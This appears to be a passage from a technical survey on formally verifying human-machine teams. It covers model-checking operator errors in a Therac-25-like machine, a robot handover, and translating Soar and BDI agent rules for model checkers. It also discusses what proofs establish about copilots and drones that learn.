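They tried the method on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current and a spreader that weakens the radiation before it reaches the patient. The safety property is that the beam never fires at X-ray power while the spreader is out of place.

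With an operator who made no errors, the model checker proved the property in under a second. With one error allowed, it found this counterexample:

1. The operator should give electron treatment but presses X instead of E. The machine selects X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator notices the wrong treatment on the screen, goes back and presses E. The spreader moves away, but the power hasn't yet dropped.
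3. The operator confirms the treatment, waits until the machine shows that the beam is ready, and fires. The patient receives the beam at X-ray power without the spreader.

Only the first key press was an error. After that the operator followed the correct procedure, including the steps for fixing the mistake. The researchers changed the machine so that it shows the beam as ready only when the power is right. The checker then proved the property for up to four errors. This proof assumes much less about the operator than one that requires perfect behaviour, but it still assumes that the task model is right.

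The number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed, and one small test with 16 possible actions and eight errors ran out of memory. The results also depend on which kinds of error the program can produce. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generate errors by having the person misapply the conditions for starting, repeating or finishing activities. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser report in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (2019) that generators based on wrong actions and generators based on lapses of attention each missed a fault that the other kind found.

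Their own generator covers both kinds, and in their tests the number of states grew only about linearly with the error limit. They applied it to the procedure by which an Apache helicopter pilot identifies a target, requests clearance by radio and fires. The property they checked, that the pilot never fires on a target on the friendly side of a border, held when the pilot made no errors. They then introduced errors at different points in the procedure. These 56 checks took 34 hours in total and found 39 erroneous behaviours that could lead to friendly fire. In some, the pilot remembers the wrong location and gets clearance for that one, as has happened in real incidents. The researchers could not test the other failures because they had no helicopter.

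For the air-taxi pilot, a generator of this kind would try both silence and pressing "agree" instead of "disagree". Property 8 would still hold if the pilot pressed the wrong button, because it depends on the answer the copilot receives and not on what the pilot meant, but the pilot's veto would be lost. Trying more errors therefore helps only if the team properties cover the harm those errors can do.

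These methods treat common and very unlikely slips alike. Bolton, Zheng and Kang extend the methods with error probabilities in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, but someone has to supply those probabilities.

### Measuring a handover between a robot and a person

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares a probabilistic model with a simulation and an experiment. In all three, the humanoid robot BERT 2 picks up an object and offers it to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

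The formal model used PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability that a property holds. At first, the three methods disagreed. PRISM gave a success rate of almost 100%, while the simulated robot succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts and the real robot, tested with ten volunteers, succeeded in 88 of 100.

The simulated gripper dropped the object far too often, so the researchers corrected the simulation. They then changed the PRISM model step by step.

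| PRISM model | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Original, with guessed sensor error rates | almost 100% |
| With measured sensor error rates | almost 100% |
| With one reading per sensor instead of repeated readings | 90.0% |
| With a 2% chance of gripper failure | 88.2% |
| With a 0.2% chance of a motion-planning failure | 88.0% |

The number of readings made the biggest difference. In the original model, a sensor that missed the person's hand could try again until it succeeded. But the measured error rates were for whole handovers, not single readings. After the corrections, the probability of success is simply the chance that nothing goes wrong with the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the gripper or the motion planner:

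0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The corrected simulation gave 87.8%. The agreement adds little evidence for the success rate itself, although Webster and colleagues conclude that it increases confidence in the result. Three of the four numbers in the calculation come from the same 100 trials whose result it reproduces, and the researchers also tuned the simulation to those trials. The comparison was more useful for finding mistakes in the models. The simulation also exposed a software crash that never occurred in the experiment.

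This work doesn't test the human contract very hard. The person in the PRISM model never loses interest and always looks, reaches and pulls correctly, because the researchers wanted to study the robot. The volunteers had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and eight of the ten had experience with robots. Even so, four never failed and one failed in four of ten attempts, so the average success rate of 88% doesn't describe every user.

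The experiment also shows that human failures can be hard to separate from machine failures. Seven times, the pressure sensor didn't register the person's pull. The researchers found that those volunteers had pulled more gently than in other trials. PRISM treats this as a sensor error, while the corrected simulation reproduces it with a person who sometimes pulls less hard. An engineer could fix it with a more sensitive sensor or a contract that requires a firmer pull, but could check only the sensor before use.

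One safety requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The experiment didn't test this, because the volunteers were ready every time. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the requirement would be met, but it used a model in which the person always behaves correctly, so the result is weak evidence about people who don't.

### Learning an automaton from a simulated driver

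A model of the person can be learned instead of written by hand. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) used a learning algorithm to build a finite automaton, a model with a limited number of states, of a driver following another car. The algorithm learned from a simulated driver, not from observations of people. The simulation runs on ACT-R, a program that imitates human perception, memory and decision-making in cycles of about 50 milliseconds.

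The algorithm gives the simulated driver sequences of distances to the car in front and records how the driver accelerates or brakes. It groups histories that lead to the same later behaviour, and each group becomes a state of an automaton. It then compares the automaton with the simulated driver on random sequences and corrects any differences it finds. With four levels of distance, measured in seconds of driving time, the automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each level in each state.

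Recordings of real drivers may not contain rare, dangerous behaviour, but researchers can put a simulated driver in any situation and restart the simulation as often as they like.

Next, they treated driving as a game in which the automation tries to keep the car from hitting the one in front, while the driver, the other car and errors in perceiving the distance may work against it. The tool UPPAAL found a winning strategy, so the automation can prevent a collision whatever the other players do within the model. The automation normally leaves the driver alone, warns the driver when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high.

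The guarantee applies to the 13-state driver, which always responds the same way to the same sequence of distances, so the proof covers many traffic situations but only one style of driving. Random tests can miss differences between the automaton and the simulated driver, which may also differ from real drivers. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running the strategy with the full simulated driver and using any failures to improve the automaton, but had not yet done so. They leave tests with real people to future work.

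### Assuming nothing about the person

A critic could object that these human models are unverified components. An analyst writes the task model, a few volunteers provide the failure rates, and an algorithm learns the driver automaton from another program. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser accept that the results could be meaningless if the model doesn't match the real system, and that an accurate task analysis takes extensive knowledge and observation. The objection is especially awkward when the AI agent is learned too, because engineers who won't trust a neural network without a proof would be relying on an unverified model of the pilot.

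One option is to model the human as non-deterministic, able to do anything the interface allows at any time. A property that holds for this model holds for every real pilot, attentive or not, as long as the model includes every action by the pilot that could affect the property.

Most of the nine air-taxi properties pass this test because they follow from the copilot's contract or from the definition of a reliable sensor. Only properties 1 and 8 need the pilot to answer. An unprompted "agree" does no harm, because the copilot recommends keeping the active sensor while it is reliable, so agreeing changes nothing.

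Property 1 requires the pilot to respond, so it must be dropped. Property 8 still holds in a weaker form: if an unreliable sensor is active, then the pilot disagreed *or did not answer*, or the sensor became unreliable at this step, or no sensor was reliable at the previous step. The proof no longer needs the pilot's contract, because in the remaining case the copilot's rules imply that the pilot can't have agreed.

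The weaker property, however, lets the aircraft fly on an unreliable GPS for the whole flight if the pilot never answers. If the five-second rule applied to every error level, engineers might be able to prove that an unreliable sensor stays in use for more than about five seconds only if the pilot objects or no reliable sensor is available. This would hold for any pilot, because it would depend on the copilot, whose software can be checked.

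Some properties can't be proved if the person may take any action. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out that a pilot can always crash an aircraft, so no proof that allows every pilot action can show that the aircraft won't crash. A non-deterministic model of the human can also produce counterexamples that no real person would act out and that give engineers little idea of what the person was trying to do.

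Bolton and colleagues therefore suggest combining the models. Engineers can use the non-deterministic human model for properties that must hold whatever the person does, and a task model for properties that depend on the person following the procedure. They can then add errors to the task model to see how much error the second group of properties can withstand. In the aborted-landing scenario, for example, only the pilot can see the damaged vehicle on the landing pad, so any proof that the aircraft won't land on it has to assume that the pilot looks.

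## Turning hand-written rules into a model that can be checked

A model checker can search the air-taxi copilot exhaustively, which it could never do with the pilot, because people wrote down the copilot's rules. But those rules first have to be turned into variables, states and transitions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a program that does this automatically, translating the rules from Soar, the copilot's programming language, into the input language of nuXmv, a symbolic model checker from the Italian research institute FBK. According to FBK's *The nuXmv model checker*, the tool uses SMT solving for models with infinitely many states. The copilot needs this because its throttle and altitude are real numbers.

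### How a Soar agent decides

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, decision-making and learning that resembles human thinking. The programmer adds the knowledge for a particular job, mostly as if-then rules.

A Soar agent works in cycles. Rules whose conditions match the current situation propose operators, which are candidate actions such as "take off". Soar selects one operator, and other rules carry it out. Rules can guide the selection by attaching preferences to operators, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) lists "acceptable", "better" and "worse" among them. If there is no operator to choose, or the preferences don't determine which one to select, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate with its own decision process to resolve the impasse, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes.

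The copilot's rules fall into seven groups: initialisation, error detection, unreliable sensor, landing, aborted landing, final touchdown and idling. A separate Java program calculates how far the sensors differ, works out routes over less populated areas and finds nearby airports. The Soar rules decide what to do with the results. The translation covers only the rules, so any proof about the copilot takes the Java program's results as given.

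### Translating the takeoff rule

The takeoff rule, which applies in vertical flight mode when the throttle is below 0.9, illustrates how the translator processes all the rules.

1. **Collect the variables.** The translator lists everything that the rules' conditions and actions mention and removes duplicates. The takeoff rule contributes the copilot's state, the flight mode, the throttle and the name of the current operator.
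2. **Infer their types.** Soar doesn't require types, but nuXmv does, so the translator has to work them out from how the rules use each variable. The takeoff rule compares the throttle with 0.9, so the throttle must be a real number. The flight mode takes words as values, so the translator gathers every word that any rule uses for it, such as "vertical" and "horizontal", into a list of possible values.
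3. **Expand the shorthand.** Soar rules use short local names. The takeoff rule has one for the current state, another for the flight data that arrives in that state, and a third for the throttle reading in that data. The translator replaces the whole chain with one name, `state_io_throttle`, that means the same thing in every rule.
4. **Build the cycle.** A control variable has two values, "start" and "run". In "start", the model evaluates the conditions of all the operators to see which it can select. In "run", it applies the selected rule.
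5. **Write the transitions.** For each variable, the translator writes a list of cases that gives the variable's next value.

For the operator's name, the takeoff rule becomes one case in such a list:

| Part of the rule | In nuXmv |
|---|---|
| The model is applying a rule | `state = run` |
| The copilot is in its takeoff state | `state_name = takeoff` |
| The flight mode is vertical | `state_flight-mode = vertical` |
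| The throttle is below 0.9 | `state_io_throttle < 0.9` |
| If all of these hold, the next operator is takeoff | `takeoff` |
| If no case applies, the operator stays the same | `TRUE : state_operator_name` |

The last line has no counterpart in the Soar rule. A transition has to give every variable a next value, so the translator must add a default.

Priorities depend on the order of the cases. nuXmv uses the first case whose condition is true, so the translator puts operators with a priority at the top of the list and the others at the bottom. This gives only two levels of priority, whereas Soar's preferences can rank several operators against one another. If two rules without priority match at the same moment, the model always takes the one higher in the list, but Soar would reach an impasse unless a preference settled the choice. A proof could then depend on an order that exists only in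 the model. Engineers can test for this by having nuXmv check whether the conditions of two such rules are ever true together.

### Standing in for the aircraft

The rules determine how the copilot reacts to its inputs, but not how the aircraft responds to the copilot. Unless the model constrains the inputs, they can take any value at any step. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran nuXmv without such constraints, it returned counterexamples in which the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle. In others, the sensors went wrong but returned to normal before the copilot had diagnosed the error.

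The researchers therefore added an input template, a set of constraints that represents the dynamics of the AW609. It includes the relationship between throttle and altitude and the thresholds at which a sensor counts as being in error. They took it from X-Plane, the flight simulator where they also flew their scenarios.

The counterexample with the altitude at zero is clearly spurious, since a working aircraft would climb. One property they checked was that the altitude eventually exceeds 10,000, and no set of rules can guarantee that unless the model connects altitude to throttle. But a sensor that recovers quickly is realistic in this scenario, since a GPS signal can fade behind one building and return after the next. If the template rules this out, the proofs don't cover a copilot that asks the pilot to abandon a GPS that has already recovered.

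The template is an assumption in the copilot's contract, so the team theorem depends on it too. Someone has to justify it by comparing it with the real aircraft, because agreement with X-Plane shows only that the model matches the simulator.

### Fifty queries and nine errors

The researchers ran 24 queries for the unreliable-sensor scenario, which took 6 to 67 steps of execution, and 26 for the aborted landing, which took 44 to 140. Some queries checked that the copilot reached a certain point, such as the transition out of takeoff, and others checked that a limit always held. The rest concerned normal operation, responses to events and fault handling.

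Together with the simulations and the proof of the team properties, this work exposed nine errors:

| Type | Error |
|---|---|
| Design | The copilot had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the interface software was handling it. |
| Design | No rule covered a throttle of exactly 0.9. |
| Design | The copilot missed the pilot's choice of landing site after an aborted landing. |
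| Design | The copilot didn't reset the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it. |
| Design | The copilot didn't check that a replacement sensor was reliable. |
| Requirement | The rule for recommending a sensor had misplaced parentheses. |
| Requirement | The pilot's contract had the pilot choosing a landing site one step too late. |
| Translation | The translator included a Soar variable that has no role in the copilot's behaviour. |
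| Translation | The translator declared some real numbers as whole numbers. |

Two of the five design errors left the copilot without a rule for something the pilot had told it. A proof based on the contracts can't reveal errors like these, because it assumes that the copilot satisfies its contract.

The throttle error came from two conditions, one for a throttle below 0.9 and one for a throttle above it. At exactly 0.9 neither was true, so the throttle went past its upper limit of 1.0. The default line in the translated model may explain why. It keeps the current operator when no case applies, so an operator that raises the throttle stays selected and can raise it again. Including 0.9 in one of the two conditions fixes the error. A simulated flight reveals the error only if the throttle reaches exactly 0.9, whereas nuXmv checks every value the template allows. An engineer should still replay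 the counterexample on the real copilot, because Soar treats a missing choice as an impasse and may not keep the old operator as the model does.

The replacement-sensor error is a departure from the contract. Before changing sensors, the copilot in the team model checks that the new one is reliable, but the Soar copilot recommended a switch without checking. Properties 2 to 4 of the team proof show when this does harm. They establish that there is never exactly one reliable sensor, so if the GPS is unreliable and any other sensor is reliable, both of the others must be. Any switch away from the GPS then leads to a reliable sensor, checked or not. The missing check matters when all three sensors disagree. The contract tells the copilot to leave the active sensor alone in that case, but the software could ask the pilot to exchange one suspect sensor for another. (This assumes that the software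 judges reliability in the same way as the contract.)

The researchers noticed this error while working out how to express the AGREE contracts as nuXmv properties. No query failed because of it.

### Contracts and queries that match only in intent

The contracts were hard to express in nuXmv because some of the researchers had designed the software while others had modelled the team, and the software and the team model had different interfaces. For example, the team model has a variable for the recommended sensor, but the Soar copilot doesn't. The logics also differ, since AGREE's contracts refer to earlier steps and nuXmv properties can't easily do that. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore checked the closest equivalent of each requirement, and they acknowledge that some match only in intent.

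The most important case is the rule that the active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees to a recommended replacement. In the team model, this rule holds at every step. nuXmv verified that the translated copilot's choice of a new sensor stays empty until the pilot agrees while the copilot is reporting an excessive error in the GPS, the Lidar or the IMU.

The verified property is weaker in several ways. It covers only the first change, because an "until" formula doesn't restrict what happens after its second condition becomes true. A copilot that asked once and then changed sensors freely would satisfy it. The property also doesn't require the replacement to be reliable, which is why the faulty copilot passed.

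In another respect, the property is too strong. It uses "until" in the strict sense, so it fails on any trace in which the pilot never agrees. nuXmv proved the property, so every complete trace of the model must include a sensor error and the pilot's agreement. That fits a rehearsed scenario, but the contract also has to hold on flights where the pilot rejects every warning or nothing goes wrong.

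Some of the other queries may be weaker than they look. For normal operation and for faults, the researchers list the form F(X p → q), which means that at some point, if p is true at the next step, then q is true now. Taken literally, a single moment when p is false at the next step satisfies it. An engineer who wants the condition to hold at every step needs "always" in place of "eventually".

A closer match is possible if the model stores a variable's previous value in an extra variable, so that a property can compare the two at every step, as the AGREE contract does. The researchers propose to build future agents from the interface and requirements in the team model, and to keep both up to date as the design changes.

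### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

Declaring the air brake variable with the wrong type had a worse effect than any of the design errors, and every property that should have failed was proved. This probably happened because the translator had declared the air brake as a whole number while a rule set it to a fraction. No next state can satisfy both, so the model has no complete traces, and every property of the form "along all futures" is vacuously true. Contradictory contracts make a team proof vacuous in the same way.

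The researchers became suspicious because the properties were proved immediately. A more dependable safeguard is to include some properties that should fail, such as "the throttle never rises above zero", and to distrust the model if they pass.

The translator has no proof of correctness. As with an abstraction, such a proof would only need to show that every run of the agent has a counterpart in the model. Extra runs in the model cause only false alarms, but a missing run may be the one that violates the property. Translation steps that remove runs, such as fixing the order of rules and applying the input template, therefore need the most justification.

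Delays are another source of missing runs. In the working system, a command from Soar took time to pass through the Java program and take effect, and the copilot would issue it again in the meantime. The researchers fixed this by storing a copy of the last command until it had taken effect. The components of a nuXmv model all advance together, so the model includes such a delay only if someone adds it.

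### Checking the agent program itself

Engineers can avoid the translator by running the model checker on the agent's own program. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) do this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*. A BDI agent stores its beliefs (what it currently takes to be true, such as that thruster x is broken), its desires (its long-term goals) and its intentions (the goals it is pursuing now). The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of actions, so a plan is much like a Soar rule.

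Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever a run could continue in more than one way, the machine records that point and later returns to try the alternatives. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the same code the agent will run in operation, but does so beforehand, so the check doesn't slow the agent down. The check runs the language's own interpreter, so priorities and default behaviour don't have to be modelled separately.

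Dennis and colleagues applied AJPF to the software for a group of satellites flying in formation. Engineers had already tested this software in simulation and on physical equipment, but the check revealed missing plans. For example, the software had no suitable response if a thruster broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. Each rule looked sensible on its own, but together the rules left some cases uncovered, as the copilot's rules did at 0.9.

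According to Dennis in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, wrong priorities are another typical error. Her simplest example is a robot with two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. There are only four combinations of obstacle and path to check. If the plans are in the wrong order, the robot acts correctly in three of them but keeps driving when there is both an obstacle and a path.

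Program model checking is slow because a real program goes through many more small steps than a model of it. Checking one satellite with no thruster failures took 12 seconds and covered 33 states. When any of three thrusters could fail, it took an hour and 19 minutes to cover 16,609 states, or about 3.5 states a second. In *Two-stage agent program verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) extended AJPF so that it can generate a model from the agent program and export it to other model checkers. They argue that this can make checking more efficient and allows more kinds of property to be checked. The results then depend on the export being correct, although AJPF produces the model from the program's actual behaviour rather than from the text of its rules.

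### What a proof about beliefs establishes

The AJPF proofs concern the choices an agent makes given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent never believes something bad is happening, or never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. They do not try to prove that nothing bad ever happens, so they can leave the physical world out of the model. They list every belief that could arrive from the sensors, and the checker tries all combinations.

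To prove something about the world, the researchers need further assumptions, which they state as separate formulas. In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person trapped under rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it can see a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The researchers then assumed that the robot sees a person exactly when both are in the same square, that it is always where it believes itself to be, and that the person doesn't move. From AJPF's result and these assumptions, a separate theorem prover derived that the robot will find the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

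In practice, it is easy to confuse what an agent believes with what is true. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe a robot for inspecting nuclear stores. A small BDI agent monitors the robot and must stop it immediately when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The agent's only plan is to send the stop command when it believes the robot is too close, and then add the belief that the robot has stopped. AJPF verified that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.

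The agent acquires that second belief by carrying out its plan, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. The property also replaces "immediately" with "eventually", because AJPF can't express deadlines or even the "next" operator. In the test environment the researchers list, only the belief "stopped" arrives at random, so the property is vacuously true unless another part of the environment supplies "too close".

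The agent's stop command reaches the wheels through a short Python program. The researchers rewrote its logic by hand in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and proved that the rewritten version sends a speed of zero whenever there is a request to stop. As with the Soar translator, this leaves open whether the verified version behaves like the one on the robot. In the laboratory, the robot stopped each time, even when the researchers moved obstacles into its way. They note that stopping isn't always safe, for instance if the robot stops beside a hazard.

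Trying every combination of beliefs avoids the problem of an input template that excludes too much, but it takes more computation. Dennis compares the two approaches on an agent for a car's cruise control. With all combinations allowed, one check took 32 minutes and explored 4,906 states. When she and her colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the check took 8 minutes and explored 1,677 states.

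To see what happens when such an assumption is false, they removed the part of the program that overrides a driver who accelerates dangerously. The altered program still passed the check with the assumptions but was incorrect without them. They ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, and a run-time monitor that compared events with the assumptions raised a warning. A similar monitor for the air-taxi template could report a sensor that recovers sooner than the template allows.

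Checking the program itself also leaves a gap between contracts and queries. In another of Dennis's examples, two BDI agents control a rescue rover, and a contract requires one of them to choose the location with the strongest heat signal, unless the rover has to recharge. AJPF proved this only for particular locations that the researchers had put into the test environment. The contract covers all locations, so this proves only part of it.

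### Translating Soar and ACT-R by hand

The Soar translator works only for Soar. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) want a method that also works for other architectures, including ACT-R, the architecture used for the simulated driver. They start from the Common Model of Cognition, a proposed standard description of the parts these architectures share, such as working memory, long-term memory and a central controller that applies rules.

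The researchers built three small models in both Soar and ACT-R. One eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, with eating first. Another learns sentences that place people in locations and later recognises them. The third measures out a given amount of water using a three-litre and a five-litre jug. The researchers translated all three into nuXmv's language by hand and found the work tedious and error-prone, even for models this small. They plan to write a compiler to automate the translation.

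They ran no automated verification, so the paper shows that engineers can put the models into a checkable form but proves nothing about how the models behave. One property they had in mind was that a model always halts. The water jugs model might not, since they note that the ACT-R version may loop.

The translations also omit the features that are hardest to express as fixed rules. ACT-R's memory retrieval is partly random, and its preferences between rules change with experience. Soar can turn the solution of an impasse into a new rule, a process called chunking. If an agent adds rules this way during a flight, a proof about the rules that were translated no longer covers everything the agent might do.

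## Rules with a learned part: when learning stays checkable

Chunking is only one way a Soar agent can learn. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, treats reinforcement learning as a separate mechanism. Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers an agent uses to choose between actions its rules already propose, and adds no rules. The extended air-taxi copilot uses reinforcement learning, and engineers can still prove a good deal about it.

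### What the copilot can learn

The extended copilot that Ganeriwala and colleagues describe follows hand-written rules at both ends of the error scale. It never alerts the pilot when a sensor's error is in the normal range and always does when the error is in the safety range. At the levels in between, 1 and 2, it learns whether the individual pilot wants an alert, separately for the GPS, the Lidar and the IMU.

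Each of these choices is between two operators, "warn" and "do not warn", each with a score. Rewards raise or lower the scores, and the copilot increasingly picks the operator that has led to more reward. Soar uses the scores only when the rules leave both operators open, so no score can stop an alert that the rules require.

In each training trial, the researchers introduced a random error and the copilot decided whether to alert. The copilot received +1 if its decision matched the scripted pilot's preference and −1 if it didn't. Neogi and colleagues report that the researchers had no principled way to decide when to stop training, so they ran 50 trials and checked that the scores had settled.

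The script gave the copilot more feedback than a real pilot would, because it also gave feedback on decisions not to alert. The pilot's contract allows an answer only after an alert, so in flight the copilot would get feedback only on the alerts it raised. If it had wrongly learned to ignore level 2 errors in the GPS, nothing would correct the mistake unless it sometimes raised an alert anyway.

### Sixty-four policies

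Three sensors with two intermediate levels each make six yes-or-no choices, so the copilot can settle on any of 2⁶ = 64 policies. Ganeriwala and colleagues list one of them as the pilot's preferences:

| Sensor | Normal (fixed) | Level 1 (learned) | Level 2 (learned) | Safety (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | no alert | alert | no alert | alert |
| Lidar | no alert | alert | alert | alert |
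| IMU | no alert | no alert | no alert | alert |

Engineers could build and check 64 versions of the copilot's model, or build a single model that leaves the six choices open. If each choice can take either value at the start and then keeps it, one search covers all 64 policies. If the choices can also change at every step, the search covers a copilot that is still learning.

A copilot that is still learning doesn't follow any one of the 64 policies. Its scores change with every reward, and it picks partly at random so that it tries both options. One of the selection methods the researchers tried was Boltzmann selection, which picks "warn" with probability

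1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

where a is the score for "warn", b is the score for "do not warn", and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. With the project's final scores of about 1.70 and −1.60 and a temperature of 1, the copilot would still stay silent about one time in 28. Over 50 trials, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of decisions, or about 10¹⁵.

At each step the copilot either alerts or doesn't, however it decides. The model with free choices allows both options at every step, so it covers every run of the learning copilot. A property that holds on all runs of this model also holds for the learning copilot before, during and after training, with any pilot and any reward scheme, and the verifier doesn't have to model the scores. As with any abstraction, a counterexample may be a run that the real system would never produce, such as one in which the copilot alerts at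 every second step.

Leaving the choices free also takes less computation than it might seem, because the alert concerns only the sensor in use, so the model needs only one free yes-or-no choice per step. Checking the policies one by one soon becomes impractical. Neogi and colleagues found that the copilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn different preferences for different phases of flight. With four phases, the model with free choices would still need only one per step, but a policy would consist of 24 choices. Checking all of the almost 17 million possible policies would take more than six months at one second each.

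These small choices may have large consequences. The researchers fed the learned preferences into the decision to disable a sensor that seemed faulty. An alert can also start the five-second wait after which the copilot may change sensors without the pilot's agreement. A learned "yes" can therefore change which sensor the aircraft uses. The proof covers this only if an alert in the model triggers everything it triggers in the copilot.

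### Properties that depend on what was learned

Some requirements, such as the ban on alerts in the normal range, hold for every value of the free choices because learning cannot change what happens there. Others hold only for some policies. For example, requiring an alert for every level 2 error, whichever sensor is at fault, fixes three of the six choices. Only 8 of the 64 policies comply, so checking the model with free choices produces a counterexample.

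They might also require that if the copilot alerts the pilot to a level 1 error in a sensor, it also alerts the pilot to a level 2 error. Three of the four combinations for each sensor satisfy this, so 27 of the 64 policies comply. The pilot's preferences in the table don't comply, because this pilot wants to hear about small GPS errors but not larger ones. Checking the policies separately helps here because it gives the engineers a list of the ones that comply and shows them which choices they shouldn't leave to learning.

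Checking with free choices cannot prove that the copilot learns what the pilot wants. The model contains no preferences or rewards, and in some of its runs the copilot spends the whole flight doing the opposite of what the pilot asks. To prove that learning succeeds, a verifier would have to model the scores and the rule that updates them, and assume something about how consistently the pilot answers. Because the copilot picks partly at random, the result would likely be a probability of success.

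Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this with further trials and in the X-Plane simulator, and they conclude that the copilot learned the preferences. Some of their numbers don't fit that conclusion. The copilot's display shows a score of 0.95 for warning about low-level IMU errors, where the table lists no alert, and −1.00 for warning about low-level Lidar errors, where the table lists one. They also say that the scripted pilot wanted alerts only from level 2 upwards, which would explain the Lidar score but not the IMU score. The display may show a run with different preferences. If the copilot did learn the wrong preferences, a proof that doesn't assume which choices the copilot makes would still hold.

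### What the project proved about the learning copilot

Davis writes that the project gave the copilot a function that learns when the pilot wants an early warning about one sensor, and that the researchers then proved every requirement for the resulting system. Neogi and colleagues say the same, citing a 2023 conference paper by Narayan and colleagues, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. But elsewhere in their paper, Neogi and colleagues say only that nuXmv verified "select safety properties".

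For the later copilot with three sensors, Ganeriwala and colleagues report simulations of the copilot and formal results about the team, but no nuXmv proof. They add that the team model doesn't represent how the pilot's answers change the likelihood of an alert.

That omission doesn't weaken the team proof. The copilot's contract requires it not to judge a sensor unreliable in the normal range, and to do so in the safety range. If no other guarantee determines the verdict at the levels in between, AGREE has to prove the team properties for either verdict there, so the proof holds whatever the copilot learns.

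Property 8 limits when an unreliable sensor can stay in use, but it applies only to sensors that the copilot has judged unreliable. If the learned preference also determines which sensors are judged unreliable, the property may guarantee less than it did before. For example, a copilot that has learned to tolerate level 2 GPS errors can leave the GPS in use for the whole flight without violating property 8.

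The team proof still needs a copilot that keeps its contract, and this is where the published accounts leave a gap. In their paper on the Common Model of Cognition, Ganeriwala and colleagues describe a further article from the project, published in *Systems Engineering* in 2025. According to them, its framework models the agent's reinforcement learning as well as its rules and translates the agent automatically for nuXmv. What such a proof establishes depends on how the model represents the learned preferences:

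| Preferences in the model | What a proof covers |
|---|---|
| Fixed at their trained values | this copilot after this training |
| Free to change at every step | any copilot with these rules, including while it learns |
| Updated by the learning rule | this way of learning, with the pilot as modelled |

Neither Davis nor Neogi and colleagues say which of these the researchers used. Their statement that the requirements were proved is therefore safe to rely on only for a copilot that has finished learning. The project's public repository, Loonwerks' *AHMIIAS*, includes the translator and a folder of verification models, so another team could look into this.

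### When the agent writes new rules

Chunking is harder to bound. *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that loses the radio link to its ground station. Under one part of its plan, which covers populated and lightly populated areas, the drone waits one minute for the link to return and then flies back to base. Under another part, which covers only lightly populated areas, it waits eight minutes. Both parts apply over a lightly populated area.

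This overlap causes an impasse, and chunking turns the agent's solution into a new rule that applies automatically next time. The drone's agent also learned to use two-minute and four-minute timers, and to prefer shorter timers to longer ones. Under one of its new rules, the two-minute timer is better than the four-minute timer if both are candidates. The researchers think the agent really learned to check more often what it was flying over.

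A verifier who had left open the choice between one minute and eight minutes would have missed this behaviour, because neither new timer was in the original plan. New rules can also override more than scores can. Soar first looks for operators that a rule requires, then discards those that a rule prohibits or rejects, and then compares the rest as better or worse, best or worst. It uses a method such as random selection only among operators that are still tied. The drone's new rule applies at the "better or worse" stage, and a rule learned from an impasse can also require or prohibit an operator. Chunking can therefore change decisions that the hand-written rules seemed to have settled.

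After chunking, engineers have to translate the agent and check it again. Neogi and colleagues automated the translation into the input language of UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timers. Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) describe the drone study more fully in *Assuring Intelligent Systems*. UPPAAL verified six requirements. It took an average of 21 seconds on a laptop to show that the agent resolves ties by selecting the best learned solution.

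The researchers also had a safety limit on what the agent could learn: the drone must not fly over a populated area for more than a minute without a link. This limit isn't among the six requirements. The closest requirement is that the agent commands the drone to turn round in an emergency, such as when a one-minute timer runs out over a populated area. It doesn't specify how long the drone has been over the area by then, and a longer timer would increase that time.

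A 21-second check can easily be run between flights, but an agent that learns in the air could act on a new rule before the check had finished. An earlier poster by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, proposes that a Soar agent learn the best path through a pilot's checklist offline, and that engineers verify the new rules before the agent uses them in operation. The agent can't adapt during the flight, but every rule it follows has been checked.

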